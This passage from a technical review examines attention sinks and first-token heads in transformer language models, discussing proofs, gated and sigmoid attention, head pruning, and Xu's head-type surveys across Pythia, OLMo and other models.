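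Guo and colleagues found a similar switch in a head of Llama 2 7B, though this one depends on the kind of text. The head attends to various positions in GitHub code but almost only to position 0 in Wikipedia articles, so a researcher who looked only at Wikipedia would think it does nothing.

### A proof that some heads need a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a theorem about this kind of switch. In the paper's task, each sequence has a BOS token, one trigger, and ordinary tokens with random content. The model must output the average of all tokens so far except BOS at the trigger, and zero at every other position.

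Take a model with a single attention head and no MLP. Ran-Milo proves that as its largest error approaches zero, its attention to BOS approaches 1 at every position other than the trigger. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the head gives noticeable weight to an ordinary token when it should output zero. Its value vector for that token must then be close to zero. Other tokens cannot simply cancel it out, because the output also has to be zero in shorter texts without them.
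2. At the trigger, the head has to pass on the content of the same token with the same value matrix.
3. It cannot do so if the value matrix has already erased that content.

The head must attend to BOS, whose content it never needs. For models with several layers, the theorem proves only that at least one layer must have a sink at one or more positions, without identifying the layer. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, head L3H2 had no sink, while other heads had strong ones.

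A model can solve the task without a sink if ReLU replaces softmax. ReLU turns negative scores into zero and does not make the weights sum to 1, so the head can output zero by giving every token a weight of zero. Trained ReLU models did this, and their attention to BOS was close to zero throughout.

The proof applies to heads that must output nothing at some positions and pass on content at others. A head that is never useful could have small value vectors everywhere and attend to any token. Ran-Milo's task also requires an output of exactly zero, whereas real models can tolerate small additions to the residual stream. The theorem helps explain sinks in heads like the apostrophe head, but it doesn't show how many of the roughly 12,600 strong first-token heads in Llama 3.1 405B are of this type.

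### Where the two explanations differ

Attending to a position with a small value vector keeps an idle head's output small and also stops other tokens from mixing, so it fits both accounts. Barbero and colleagues themselves describe the apostrophe head as an approximate no-op. The accounts differ mainly on why a sink is needed. In the resting-place account, the need arises in a single head whenever that head has nothing to do, while in the over-mixing account it arises from the whole model and increases with depth.

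Ran-Milo's one-layer models are evidence for the first view. They put nearly all their attention on BOS even though their texts have only 16 tokens, which leaves hardly any mixing to prevent. A sink can therefore form without over-mixing, but over-mixing could still be why large models have so many sinks.

The Llama 3.1 models differ in both depth and number of heads, so comparing them doesn't separate the two effects. To isolate depth, one could train models that differ only in their number of layers, with the same number of heads per layer and the same text length. If over-mixing drives the sinks, each head's attention to position 0 should increase with depth even when the head has the same amount of work to do. One could also vary the number of heads at a fixed depth.

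### Sigmoid attention

If heads attend to the first token because softmax gives them no way to attend to nothing, the sink should disappear once they have one. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with a sigmoid,

$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_{ij}}},$$

without dividing by the sum. Each weight lies between 0 and 1 regardless of the others, so a head can ignore every token by giving them all low scores. To compare the models, they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to 1, but only for the measurement:

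| Model | Attention | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 60 million parameters | softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| | sigmoid | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| | sigmoid, weights sum to 1 | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| 1 billion parameters | softmax | 45.11% | 3.07 |
| | sigmoid | 2.46% | 3.10 |

The sink almost disappears with sigmoid attention and returns when the weights have to sum to 1 again, which is strong evidence that normalisation causes it. The loss improves slightly in the small model and worsens slightly in the larger one, so these models do not need first-token heads to predict well.

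### A learned term in the softmax

Another way to let a head attend to nothing is an additional term in the softmax denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

The weights then sum to less than 1. With $b = 4$ and five tokens that all score 0, the tokens together receive about 8% of the attention. OpenAI's gpt-oss models learn a separate $b$ for each head. They have no public counterpart trained without this term, so models with and without it can't be compared directly.

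Gu and colleagues tested a variant that gave each head an additional learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The formula is the same, except that $b$ depends on the current query. In the small model, the sink rate at position 0 fell from 18.18% to 0.00%, while 73.34% of heads had a sink at the additional key. The loss was 3.72, compared with 3.73 without the key. A target outside the text evidently worked as well as the first token.

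They then lengthened the additional value, which was fixed, so training could not shrink it. At length 20 in one direction, only 1.51% of heads still used the additional key as a sink, and 25.88% used position 0 again. The loss stayed at 3.71. Heads seem to use a position as a sink when its value adds little to their output.

The extra term in the softmax denominator may have to be learned. Sun and colleagues added a key and value fixed at zero, which is equivalent to setting $b = 0$ and adds exactly 1 to the denominator, but massive activations still formed at position 0. A term that small has little effect on a head's attention weights when its ordinary scores are well above 0.

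### A gate on each head

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept the softmax and added a gate after it. The gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the residual stream at the current position. This lets a head add almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

They trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 2.5 billion of its parameters for each token. The activation column gives the largest value in the residual stream, averaged over layers:

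| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One for each coordinate of a head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One for each head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| The same for every text | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

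The two gates that nearly remove the sink are the ones that can switch off a single head at a particular position. A shared gate cannot switch off one head without the others, and a gate on the value vectors depends on the token the head attends to rather than the current token. A gate that cannot go below 0.5 never switches a head off, and it leaves the sink almost unchanged. This pattern closely fits the resting-place explanation, in which each head needs its own way to switch off in response to the current token.

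Attention sinks also persist here when massive activations shrink. With gated value vectors, the largest activation falls by almost nine tenths, but the first token still gets 29.7% of the attention.

Gates also make the attention block non-linear, which can lower perplexity on its own, so the better perplexity does not show that sinks are harmful. The gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 achieved nearly half of the full improvement even though the sink remained. Normalising each head's output, without any gate, lowered perplexity to 5.847.

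Qiu and colleagues also trained gated models of 1.7 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens and found no sink in them either. They compared gated and ordinary models on long texts using RULER, a benchmark for finding and combining information. At 32,000 tokens, a length both models had been further trained to handle, their scores were almost the same (79.77 for the gated model and 79.50 for the ordinary one). The researchers then extended both models to 128,000 tokens by adjusting the position encoding, without further training. At that length, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ordinary one 31.65.

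Barbero and colleagues call first-token attention necessary for learning to use long contexts. These results contradict that claim if it covers every architecture, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that deep models must limit mixing between tokens. The gates in the 15-billion-parameter model average only 0.116, so they also block most of what heads would otherwise pass between tokens. Repeating the Shakespeare test on a gated model would show whether the effect of changing a word spreads as little as it does in Gemma with BOS.

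### Removing the heads that attend to BOS

If first-token heads mostly do little, a model should work without them. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads one at a time from Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B and measured accuracy on MMLU. Removing a head with high attention to the first token barely changed accuracy in any of the three models, but removing a head with low attention to it sometimes had a clear effect, especially in Gemma, which has only 272 heads.

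The strongest first-token heads were mainly in the deeper layers, where removing a head had an effect close to zero on average. Llama 3.1 8B also had high scores in its early layers, where removing a head sometimes reduced accuracy. This fits Barbero and colleagues' observation that heads in the middle layers of the Llama 3.1 models are the most active.

Single removals can miss a function that several heads share, so the next step was to remove many at once. Sok and colleagues ranked the heads by their attention to the first token on MMLU questions and removed the highest-ranked ones, sparing the first and last layers. These are the results at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, without any retraining:

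| Model | Average of eight multiple-choice tests | Perplexity | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.21 → 11.27 | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% → 66.9% | 7.71 → 11.25 | 49.1% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.31 → 19.87 | 86.1% → 31.7% |

The models lose less than one percentage point on multiple-choice questions, but Llama's perplexity rises by almost half, or about 0.38 nats per token, and Qwen3 loses most of its ability to solve math problems. At 25%, Llama's MMLU score also drops, from 65.3% to 52.4%, and its perplexity reaches 20.55.

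The ranking may partly explain Qwen3's losses. It uses attention at the first step of answering an MMLU question, so a head that is idle there but active in a long calculation would look redundant. The Llama 2 head that is active on code but idle on Wikipedia text shows how this could happen. Ranking the heads on mathematical problems and repeating the test would show whether this accounts for the losses.

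These heads were still better to prune than those picked by two standard methods, one based on weight size alone and the other on weight size combined with activation size. On GSM8K, the margin over the better method was more than 12 points in every model. But neither method is a matched-random control, so it remains unclear whether attention to the first token identifies the most expendable heads within a layer.

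Attention to BOS is also a poor guide to which entire attention blocks can be removed. When Sok and colleagues used it to remove the attention blocks from 23 of the 34 layers in Gemma 3 4B, perplexity rose above 2.5 million. Even layers whose heads attend mostly to BOS must together contribute to the model's predictions.

### Why removing BOS is different

Removing the BOS token could do far more damage than removing the hundreds of idle heads that attend to it. An idle head's output is already close to zero, so removing the head deletes almost nothing. If the BOS token is removed instead, then unless another sink forms, the head's full attention weight falls on the remaining tokens, as it did when Llama 2 lost its first tokens. The head then writes an average of ordinary words into the residual stream at positions where it used to write almost nothing.

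How much the loss rises when BOS is removed depends on whether another token can replace it as the attention sink. In the Llama 3 models, an ordinary word at position 0 becomes a sink from layer 2 onwards, and the loss rises only a little. In a small model that Barbero and colleagues trained with BOS always in first place, no replacement sink formed, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

Mistral 7B is harder to explain because, without BOS, it predicts slightly better even though it has almost no sink at position 0. Its heads may attend instead to the punctuation marks and words such as "of" that had massive activations in an earlier release. Measuring how much attention these tokens gain when BOS is removed would test this.

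## Seven models from 51 million to 1 billion parameters: counts by type and layer

Xu's survey of attention heads, a preprint from May 2026, covers seven models with 51 million to 1 billion active parameters. First-token heads make up 20% to 78% of all heads in the five models for which Xu gives a share. Previous-token heads are much rarer. In the three largest models, 3% to 6% of heads pass Xu's strict test for them. The strongest previous-token head is after layer 3 in four of six models, although Xu describes these heads as concentrated in layers 0 to 3.

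### One position in a random text

| Model | Training text | Layers | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-51M (six training runs) | TinyStories, with a retrieval task mixed in | 8 | 16 |
| GPT-2 124M | FineWeb | 12 | 12 |
| Pythia 160M | the Pile | 12 | 12 |
| Pythia 410M | the Pile | 24 | 16 |
| Pythia 1B | the Pile | 16 | 8 |
| OLMo 1B | DCLM, according to Xu | 16 | 16 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | DCLM, according to Xu | 16 | 16 |

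TinyStories is a collection of simple children's stories, FineWeb and DCLM are web text, and the Pile mixes many kinds of text. The GPT-2 model has the same layout as GPT-2 small but was trained separately, so it is called the FineWeb model here. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

Xu tested six of the models on 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. In each sequence, a pair of tokens A B appears once, and A appears again as the last token. Xu measured attention from that last position and assigned each head the type with the highest selectivity ratio, if that ratio was at least 30. TS-51M was too small for this test, so Xu studied it with the retrieval task and did not count its heads by type.

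A head classified at only one position may not have the same type at others. When Xu repeated the classification of the FineWeb model at five positions, 7 of 9 previous-token heads and 11 of 14 self heads kept their type at all five.

### What the ranking leaves out

For the three smaller language models, Xu reports types only among the heads at the top of a ranking:

| Type | FineWeb model, top 30 | Pythia 160M, top 30 | Pythia 410M, top 30 | Pythia 410M, top 80 |
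|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 9 | 9 | 14 | 25 |
| First-token | 0 | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| Self | 14 | 11 | 9 | 18 |
| Induction | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unclassified | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15 |

The last column adds up to 79. Elsewhere, Xu counts 65 classified heads in that group, so one head probably belongs to a type that the table omits.

The ranking favours heads whose output differs from text to text. Xu collects a head's output at the last position of all 2,000 sequences and calculates how many directions these vectors spread over. If $p_i$ is the share of their total squared length along direction $i$, the participation ratio is

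$$PR = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

It is 1 if all outputs lie along one direction and 20 if they spread evenly over twenty. A 90–10 split between two directions gives 1.38. Xu calculates this at many checkpoints $t$ and ranks the heads by

$$I = \sum_t \max(PR_t - 1,\, 0)\;\Delta \log(\text{tokens}_t),$$

so a head ranks high if its output varied for much of training.

In random text, the previous token is different in almost every sequence, so a previous-token head's output varies widely, as does a self head's. A first-token head's output may hardly vary, because position 0 can end up with nearly the same vector whichever token is there, as in Llama 2. The table therefore overstates how common previous-token heads are compared with first-token heads. The first-token heads that reached the top 30 in Pythia may have had more varied outputs earlier in training.

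First-token heads make up 29 of the 144 heads (20.1%) in the FineWeb model, but none of its top 30. Xu puts their share in Pythia 410M at 70% or more of all heads, although they are only a quarter of its top 80. Their share of all heads is 54% in Pythia 1B and 78% in OLMo 1B, with OLMoE in between.

The ranking also misses some induction heads. Pythia 410M has 11 heads with an induction ratio of at least 50, but only three are in the top 30. Removing all 11 lowered the model's accuracy at predicting B from 3.7% to zero.

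Xu also concludes that about 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work, whatever the size of the model, but this result follows largely from the length of the lists. The top 30 of 144 heads and the top 80 of 384 are both 20.8% of the total, so the share could not exceed 20.8%. The actual shares are 19.4%, 18.8% and 16.9% because most heads on each list received a type. In the FineWeb model, adding the 29 first-token heads outside the list to the 28 classified heads already raises the share to 40%.

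A second method counts the heads whose attention to the induction target exceeds a noise level. It gives 18.1% for Pythia 160M and 18.5% for Pythia 410M, but 25.8% for Pythia 1B, 4.7% for OLMo and 27.3% for OLMoE. Xu therefore limits the claim to models of the same family and similar scale.

### From a ratio to a share of attention

Xu's printed formula for the selectivity ratio of a head that gives its target a share $a$ of its attention is

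$$r = \frac{a}{1/(T-k)},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of target positions. With 256 tokens and one target, $r = 255a$, which cannot exceed 255. Yet Xu reports ratios of up to almost 100 million.

The baseline was probably the measured average attention that the head gave to the other positions. Xu lists these averages for TS-51M, at 0.003 to 0.004 per position, and divides by them. Xu also reports switching to higher numerical precision for early checkpoints of Pythia 1B because the baseline became too small for 16-bit numbers, which would not have happened with a fixed baseline of 1/255, or 0.0039. The survey's published code should show which baseline was used.

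If the baseline is measured, the other 255 positions share the remaining attention $1-a$, so

$$r = \frac{a}{(1-a)/255}, \qquad a = \frac{r}{r+255}.$$

| Ratio | Share with the printed formula | Share with a measured baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 19.6% | 16.4% |
| 100 | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| 255 | 100% | 50% |
| 27,776 | impossible | 99.1% |
| 81,792 | impossible | 99.7% |

The conversion assumes that Xu averaged the attention over all texts before dividing. If Xu instead averaged the ratios of individual texts, a few extreme texts could dominate the result.

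Under either formula, a head with only about a tenth of its attention on position 0 can reach a ratio of 30 and count as a first-token head. The usual sink threshold of 0.3 is stricter and corresponds to a ratio of 109. Yet Xu's figure for Pythia 1B is 54%, lower than the 73% that *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* reports at the stricter threshold. Xu's longer, random texts may explain the difference, since both features tend to lower the sink rate.

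The rule also allows only one type per head. In Pythia 410M, L11H14 has a ratio of 287 for the first token (about 53% of its attention) and 124 for the induction target (about 33%). Xu's table counts it as a first-token head, but removing it alone halved the model's accuracy at predicting B, so a head with a first-token label at one position is not necessarily idle.

### Is there one extreme head per model?

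According to Xu, every model has exactly one head with an extreme preference for the previous token. This claim comes from the three smaller language models, for which the survey lists only the top head. For the three larger ones, it lists the top four:

| Model | Strongest previous-token head | Ratio | Share | Next strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb model | L6H9 | 27,776 | 99.1% | not listed |
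| Pythia 160M | L3H2 | 81,792 | 99.7% | not listed |
| Pythia 410M | L5H2 | 23,634 | 98.9% | not listed |
| Pythia 1B | L3H5 | 98 million | over 99.99% | L6H3, 99.98% |
| OLMo 1B | L11H10 | 10,477 | 97.6% | L0H5, 71.9% |
| OLMoE | L8H10 | 5,178 | 95.3% | L0H1, 90.3% |

Pythia 1B contradicts the claim that one previous-token head is far ahead of the rest, because two of its heads have ratios above a million and give practically all their attention to the previous token. OLMoE's strongest head also has no clear lead, since L0H1 and L6H6 follow at 90.3% and 89.1%. OLMo 1B and the original GPT-2 small do each have one head far ahead of the rest, which in GPT-2 small is L4H11.

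The ratio exaggerates differences between heads whose share is already close to 100%. Raising the share from 99.1% to 99.7% almost triples the ratio but would hardly change the head's output. A ratio of 98 million means the average other position gets a weight of about 0.00000001, which is below the smallest positive number the 16-bit format can represent. Xu used this format by default, so the exact value for L3H5 may be partly a rounding effect.

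Whether the smaller models have exactly one such head depends on how high the next-highest heads are. If the second-highest head in the FineWeb model were at 98%, L6H9's ratio would still be more than twice as high, but it would make little sense to call L6H9 the only extreme head.

### The layers of the strongest heads

Xu says that previous-token heads in the three larger models concentrate in layers 0 to 3. The survey names twelve of these heads, and seven are in those layers: three in Pythia 1B, three in OLMo 1B and one in OLMoE. Each model has eight or nine previous-token heads in total, and Xu doesn't give the layers of the rest, so the statement could still hold for the full sets.

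The strongest heads are more spread out across layers. Only Pythia 160M and Pythia 1B have theirs in layers 0 to 3. In the FineWeb model and OLMoE, the strongest head is just past the middle, and in OLMo 1B it is in layer 11 of 16. A search limited to the first four layers would therefore miss the strongest head in most of these models.

These results complicate the earlier comparison between GPT-2 small and Gemma 7B, in which rotary encoding seemed to explain an early previous-token head. All the Pythia and OLMo models use rotary encoding, but none has its strongest previous-token head in layer 0. OLMo 1B and OLMoE have strong heads there, with 71.9% and 90.3% of their attention on the previous token, respectively. Rotary encoding evidently allows a good previous-token head in the first layer, but a sharper one can still form much later.

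The number of previous-token heads depends on the threshold, as for the other types:

| Model | All heads | Ratio of at least 50 | Ratio of at least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 13 (10%) | 8 (6%) |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 11 (4%) | 9 (4%) |
| OLMoE | 256 | 12 (5%) | 8 (3%) |

Even the stricter threshold requires a head to put only about 28% of its attention on the previous token. Few heads pass it, partly because Xu counts a head only if the previous token is its main target. A head with 30% of its attention on the previous token and 50% on position 0 would count as a first-token head.

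### Removing the previous-token heads

Induction heads need previous-token heads to supply their keys, so removing the latter should stop a model from predicting B after the second A. Xu removed all heads with a previous-token ratio of at least 100 and measured how often B was the model's top prediction:

| Model | Heads removed | Intact model | After removal | Random control as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
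| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The drops are what we would expect from the induction circuit, but the intact models already did poorly on this task. OLMo 1B got 20 of the 2,000 sequences right, so its accuracy could fall by at most one percentage point.

The control figures probably belong to a different experiment. They are identical to the control figures Xu reports for removing three or four induction heads from each model. A control for eight or nine previous-token heads would remove more heads, largely from other layers, and would be very unlikely to give the same results to two decimal places in all three models. In the induction experiment, removing the induction heads reduced accuracy to 0.25%, 0.05% and 0.00%, and in OLMoE removing random heads instead caused a drop almost three quarters as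 large.

Some heads in OLMo 1B and OLMoE belong to both the previous-token and the induction sets, so removing the previous-token heads also removed some induction heads. This could explain part of the effect. In Pythia 1B, the two sets do not overlap.

Random ablations have unpredictable effects on Pythia 1B. In a control for a larger set of 11 induction heads, removing 11 random heads from the same layers raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Xu then tested eight more random sets, which gave accuracies between 0.65% and 28.30%, with an average of 8.02%. Something in the intact model seems to suppress the right answer, and removing certain combinations of heads stops this suppression, but further tests did not reveal the cause. A single random draw is therefore a poor baseline for this model.

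The same test gave 0.75% to 1.95% in OLMo 1B and 3.85% to 15.60% in OLMoE. The 1.30% control reported for four induction heads in OLMoE is below the OLMoE range, even though these later draws removed at least as many heads.

The FineWeb model is a better subject because its accuracy started at 16.1%. Removing three induction heads and three previous-token heads together lowered its accuracy to 0.85%, compared with 10.6% for a random control. Removing a single induction head lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while removing a single previous-token head lowered it by at most one. The strongest previous-token head, L6H9, was not among those removed, so it and others could have made up for the loss of any one of the three previous-token heads. This fits the redundancy found in the two-layer models and in GPT-2 small.

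The previous-token ablation would be more convincing with its own random controls, drawn many times, and with log-probabilities alongside accuracy.

### Labels written as programs

Xu's screen can detect only the six patterns it tests for. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, let a language model propose the patterns. They showed it a summary of where a head attends in TinyStories texts and asked for a Python program that predicts the head's attention from the text alone. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama 1.1B and Llama 3.2 3B. They then looked for the program that best fitted each head, which could be one written for another head.

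The measure of fit compares the real weights $A_{ij}$ with the predicted weights $\hat A_{ij}$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}.$$

If a fraction $o$ of the attention agrees, this score equals $o/(2-o)$. The average for GPT-2 small is 0.69 in the main text and 0.61 in an appendix table, so the best programs match roughly 76–82% of its attention.

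Hayes and colleagues grouped the programs into six categories. First-token programs dominate the early layers of GPT-2 small, and syntactic programs become more common in the middle. The first-token result seems to contradict Xu, who found no first-token heads in layer 0 or 1 of any tested model at any checkpoint. It is also hard to reconcile with the mechanism in GPT-2 small, where position 0 gets its massive activation only in layer 2.

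Text length could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose that a head attends evenly to every position it can reach. Over an 11-token sentence, like one in the researchers' example prompt, position 0 gets an average of 27% of the attention:

$$\frac{1}{11}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{11}\right)\approx 0.27.$$

At the end of Xu's 256-token sequences, the same head gives position 0 only 0.4% of its attention. So in short texts, a first-token program might be the best available match for an early head that attends broadly. Early layers were generally harder to fit than later ones, and a head gets a category even when its best program fits badly.

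The other models show a similar tendency. In TinyLlama, programs that attend to the start of the text or other fixed anchors dominate the early layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, a few types of program recur in nearly every layer, and many heads attend mostly to the first token but occasionally do something else. Hayes and colleagues present the categories as coloured maps and warn that they can hide large differences, so these results cannot replace a count.

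Their replacement experiments are more informative about first-token heads. The researchers replaced the real attention of the best-fitting heads with the programs' predictions, and compared the results with those from setting the heads' outputs to zero. In TinyLlama, the results did not visibly differ until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. The researchers infer that the first heads replaced were largely attention sinks, which can be removed with little effect on the model.

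Giving only 5–10% of the heads a program from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000%, much more than silencing the same heads did. This fits the earlier explanation of why removing BOS can do more damage than removing the idle heads. However, the categories overlap, and the researchers' own check found that they were not cleanly separated.

### How much each head writes in 67 models

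A count by type treats all heads equally, although a first-token head may add very little to the residual stream. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) weighted attention by the length of the vector that a head writes from each position. They calculated each head's share of the total in 67 models with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters.

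Within a model, these shares barely depend on the text. The ranking of heads on one document had an average correlation of 0.95 with the ranking over 169 others. To compare different models, the researchers divided each one into ten depth ranges, since individual heads have no counterparts elsewhere:

| Models compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A base model and a version derived from it | 0.99 |
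| Same architecture, different family | 0.82 |
| Same family | 0.78 |
| Different architecture | 0.37 |

How a model divides work across its layers is thus fairly characteristic of its architecture, so it is risky to assume that OLMo or Llama will have a given type of head at the same depth as Pythia. The figures describe layers better than individual heads, because the stored data contained only one average vector length for all heads in a layer. A related measure based on each head's actual output gave similar results, with correlations of 0.93 within models and 0.44 between architectures.

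The stability within a model is limited, because which heads matter depends heavily on what the model is doing, even when the text stays the same. Maiorca and colleagues also ranked heads, or groups of heads that share keys and values, by the attention they paid, once while the model repeated a document and once while it was only reading it. Across five models, the average correlation between the two rankings was just 0.28.

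Every test sequence in Xu ends where the model can repeat an earlier pair, so an induction head is likely to find a match at the last position. Elsewhere in the same sequence, the head might attend to position 0 instead. Measuring at a position without a repeat could therefore move some heads from Xu's induction count to the first-token count.

### Retraining from another seed

Each model in the survey except TS-51M comes from a single training run. A run with a different random seed, and so different initial weights, might put the same type of head elsewhere. The strongest previous-token head is L6H9 in the FineWeb model and L4H11 in the original GPT-2 small, although the two models have the same layout. They were also trained on different text, so the seed may not explain the difference.

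Xu's six runs of TS-51M isolate the effect of the seed better. The model had to recall a code word after text such as "The secret code is". In the first run, four heads in layer 0 attended to the code word, and removing them lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%. In the other five runs, the method picked out heads in layers 5 to 7. But removing the heads at the same four layer-0 positions also roughly halved accuracy in a second run, so the division between runs is less clear. The results show that a function can move between layers from run to run, but these are retrieval heads, and previous-token heads may not move in the same way.

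Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested heads of all kinds. They trained 26 designs of GPT-type model from different seeds, usually 50 times each, but five times each for the two with the layout of GPT-2 small. They matched every head in one run with the head in the same layer of another run whose attention weights on 100 prompts were most similar. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns.

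The first and last layers matched best and the middle ones worst. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in layer 0 but only 0.70 in layer 4. Even with matches allowed from any layer, the best match for most heads was at the same depth, although for heads in the middle layers it was more often in a neighbouring layer. Training with AdamW, which keeps weights from growing too large, made heads in the deeper models more consistent and barely changed perplexity.

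Bali and colleagues did not sort heads by type, and their method makes common patterns look especially stable. Several heads in one run may match the same head in another, so a run with ten first-token heads in a layer could match a run with only one. A high score therefore shows that a pattern recurs in a layer, but not that the same number of heads have it in each run. They also found that heads within the early and late layers resemble each other most, which makes good matches easier to find there. Longer prompts lowered the similarity.

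Attention can stay similar overall while individual heads change. Maiorca and colleagues compared ten runs of Pythia 410M that differed only in their seed. For each token, they added up the weighted attention it received from all heads, then removed the average effect of position. Each run's totals had a correlation of 0.94 with the average of the other nine. Attention was therefore spread across tokens in a broadly similar way in every run, but the totals don't show which heads it came from.

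Measuring every head's attention to the previous token in the same ten runs would show whether the strongest previous-token head is always in layer 5, as in Xu's Pythia 410M, and whether each run has exactly one that stands out. Measuring attention to position 0 would show how much the number of first-token heads varies between runs with the same data and architecture.

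## Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE during training: when and where the heads form

In three models with about 1 billion active parameters, the number of first-token heads kept growing long after the first induction and previous-token heads had formed. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, a June follow-up to the survey, Xu (2026) counted heads by type in saved checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. By the end of training, first-token heads made up 57.8% of all heads in Pythia, 80.9% in OLMo and 75.8% in OLMoE. Xu attributes these differences to training data and architecture, but names the wrong corpus for OLMo.

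Xu examined eight to ten checkpoints per model, using the same random text as the survey and the same threshold for first-token heads (a ratio of 30, or about a tenth of a head's attention). The earliest checkpoint comes after 2 million tokens in Pythia, 2 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE, so the first part of OLMoE's training is missing.

### From the middle layers outward

These are the numbers of first-token heads in Pythia (8 heads per layer) and OLMo (16 per layer), with layers grouped together where Xu lists them singly:

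| Model and training tokens | Layers 0–1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5–8 | 9–12 | 13–15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 128 |
| Pythia, 6B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| Pythia, 21B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 7 | 38 |
| Pythia, 300B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 27 | 26 | 13 | 74 |
| OLMo, 52B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 256 |
| OLMo, 117B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
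| OLMo, 264B | 0 | 11 | 11 | 15 | 56 | 59 | 28 | 180 |
| OLMo, 3,048B | 0 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 62 | 62 | 37 | 207 |

In Pythia, the first 14 first-token heads were scattered over layers 6 to 14. Layer 4 had none at that point, but seven of its eight heads then became first-token heads, while layers 2 and 3 never gained any. OLMoE's earliest checkpoint already had first-token heads in layers 7 to 10, 12 and 13, but layer 2 had none until about 2,500 billion tokens, halfway through training. Both models fit Xu's description that first-token heads appear in the middle layers and spread outward. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also reports a sharp rise in attention to the first token in the middle and late layers, in new training runs with the architecture of Pythia 410M.

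OLMo fits the pattern less well. Its first 19 heads were in layers 3 to 5, fairly near the bottom, and by the next checkpoint every layer from 2 upwards had them. The same two rows would appear if the heads formed from layer 3 towards the top, with layer 2 slightly late.

Xu also writes that OLMo's earliest first-token head appeared in layer 4 at 10 billion tokens, but the tables show none at 23 or 52 billion. If both were right, this head would have become a first-token head and then stopped being one, which Xu says never happened in any model. The tables are probably right, since their layer counts add up to the reported shares. The discrepancy matters because Xu uses the 10-billion-token figure to conclude that layer 2 gained its first such head after 26 times as many tokens as layer 4. If layer 4 gained its first at 117 billion tokens, the factor is only 2.3.

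### Three growth curves

The shares of first-token heads developed as follows. Pythia's share at 21 billion tokens comes from adding up the layer counts:

| Training tokens | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6B | 10.9% | – | – |
| 20–23B | 29.7% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| 80B | 46.1% | – | – |
| 104–117B | – | 7.4% | 42.2% |
| 264–300B | 57.8% (end) | 70.3% | – |
| 419B | – | – | 50.8% |
| 838B | – | – | 69.9% |
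| 1,350–1,677B | – | 80.9% | 71.5% |
| 3,048–3,355B | – | 80.9% (end) | 74.2% |
| 5,117B | – | – | 75.8% (end) |

Xu describes the curves for Pythia and OLMoE as gradual and OLMo's rise from 7.4% to 70.3% as a sharp phase transition between two adjacent published checkpoints. But those checkpoints are 70,000 training steps apart and adjacent only in Xu's sample. In its *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), Ai2, the model's developer, announces a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. The rise could have been sudden or spread over all 147 billion tokens between the two checkpoints Xu sampled.

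How steep the rise looks also depends on the scale used for training tokens. OLMo gained 63 percentage points over those 147 billion tokens, or 0.43 per billion. OLMoE rose slightly faster, gaining 39 points between 20 and 104 billion tokens, or 0.46 per billion. On a logarithmic scale, OLMo's rise is much steeper, at about 54 points per doubling of training tokens, compared with 16 for OLMoE.

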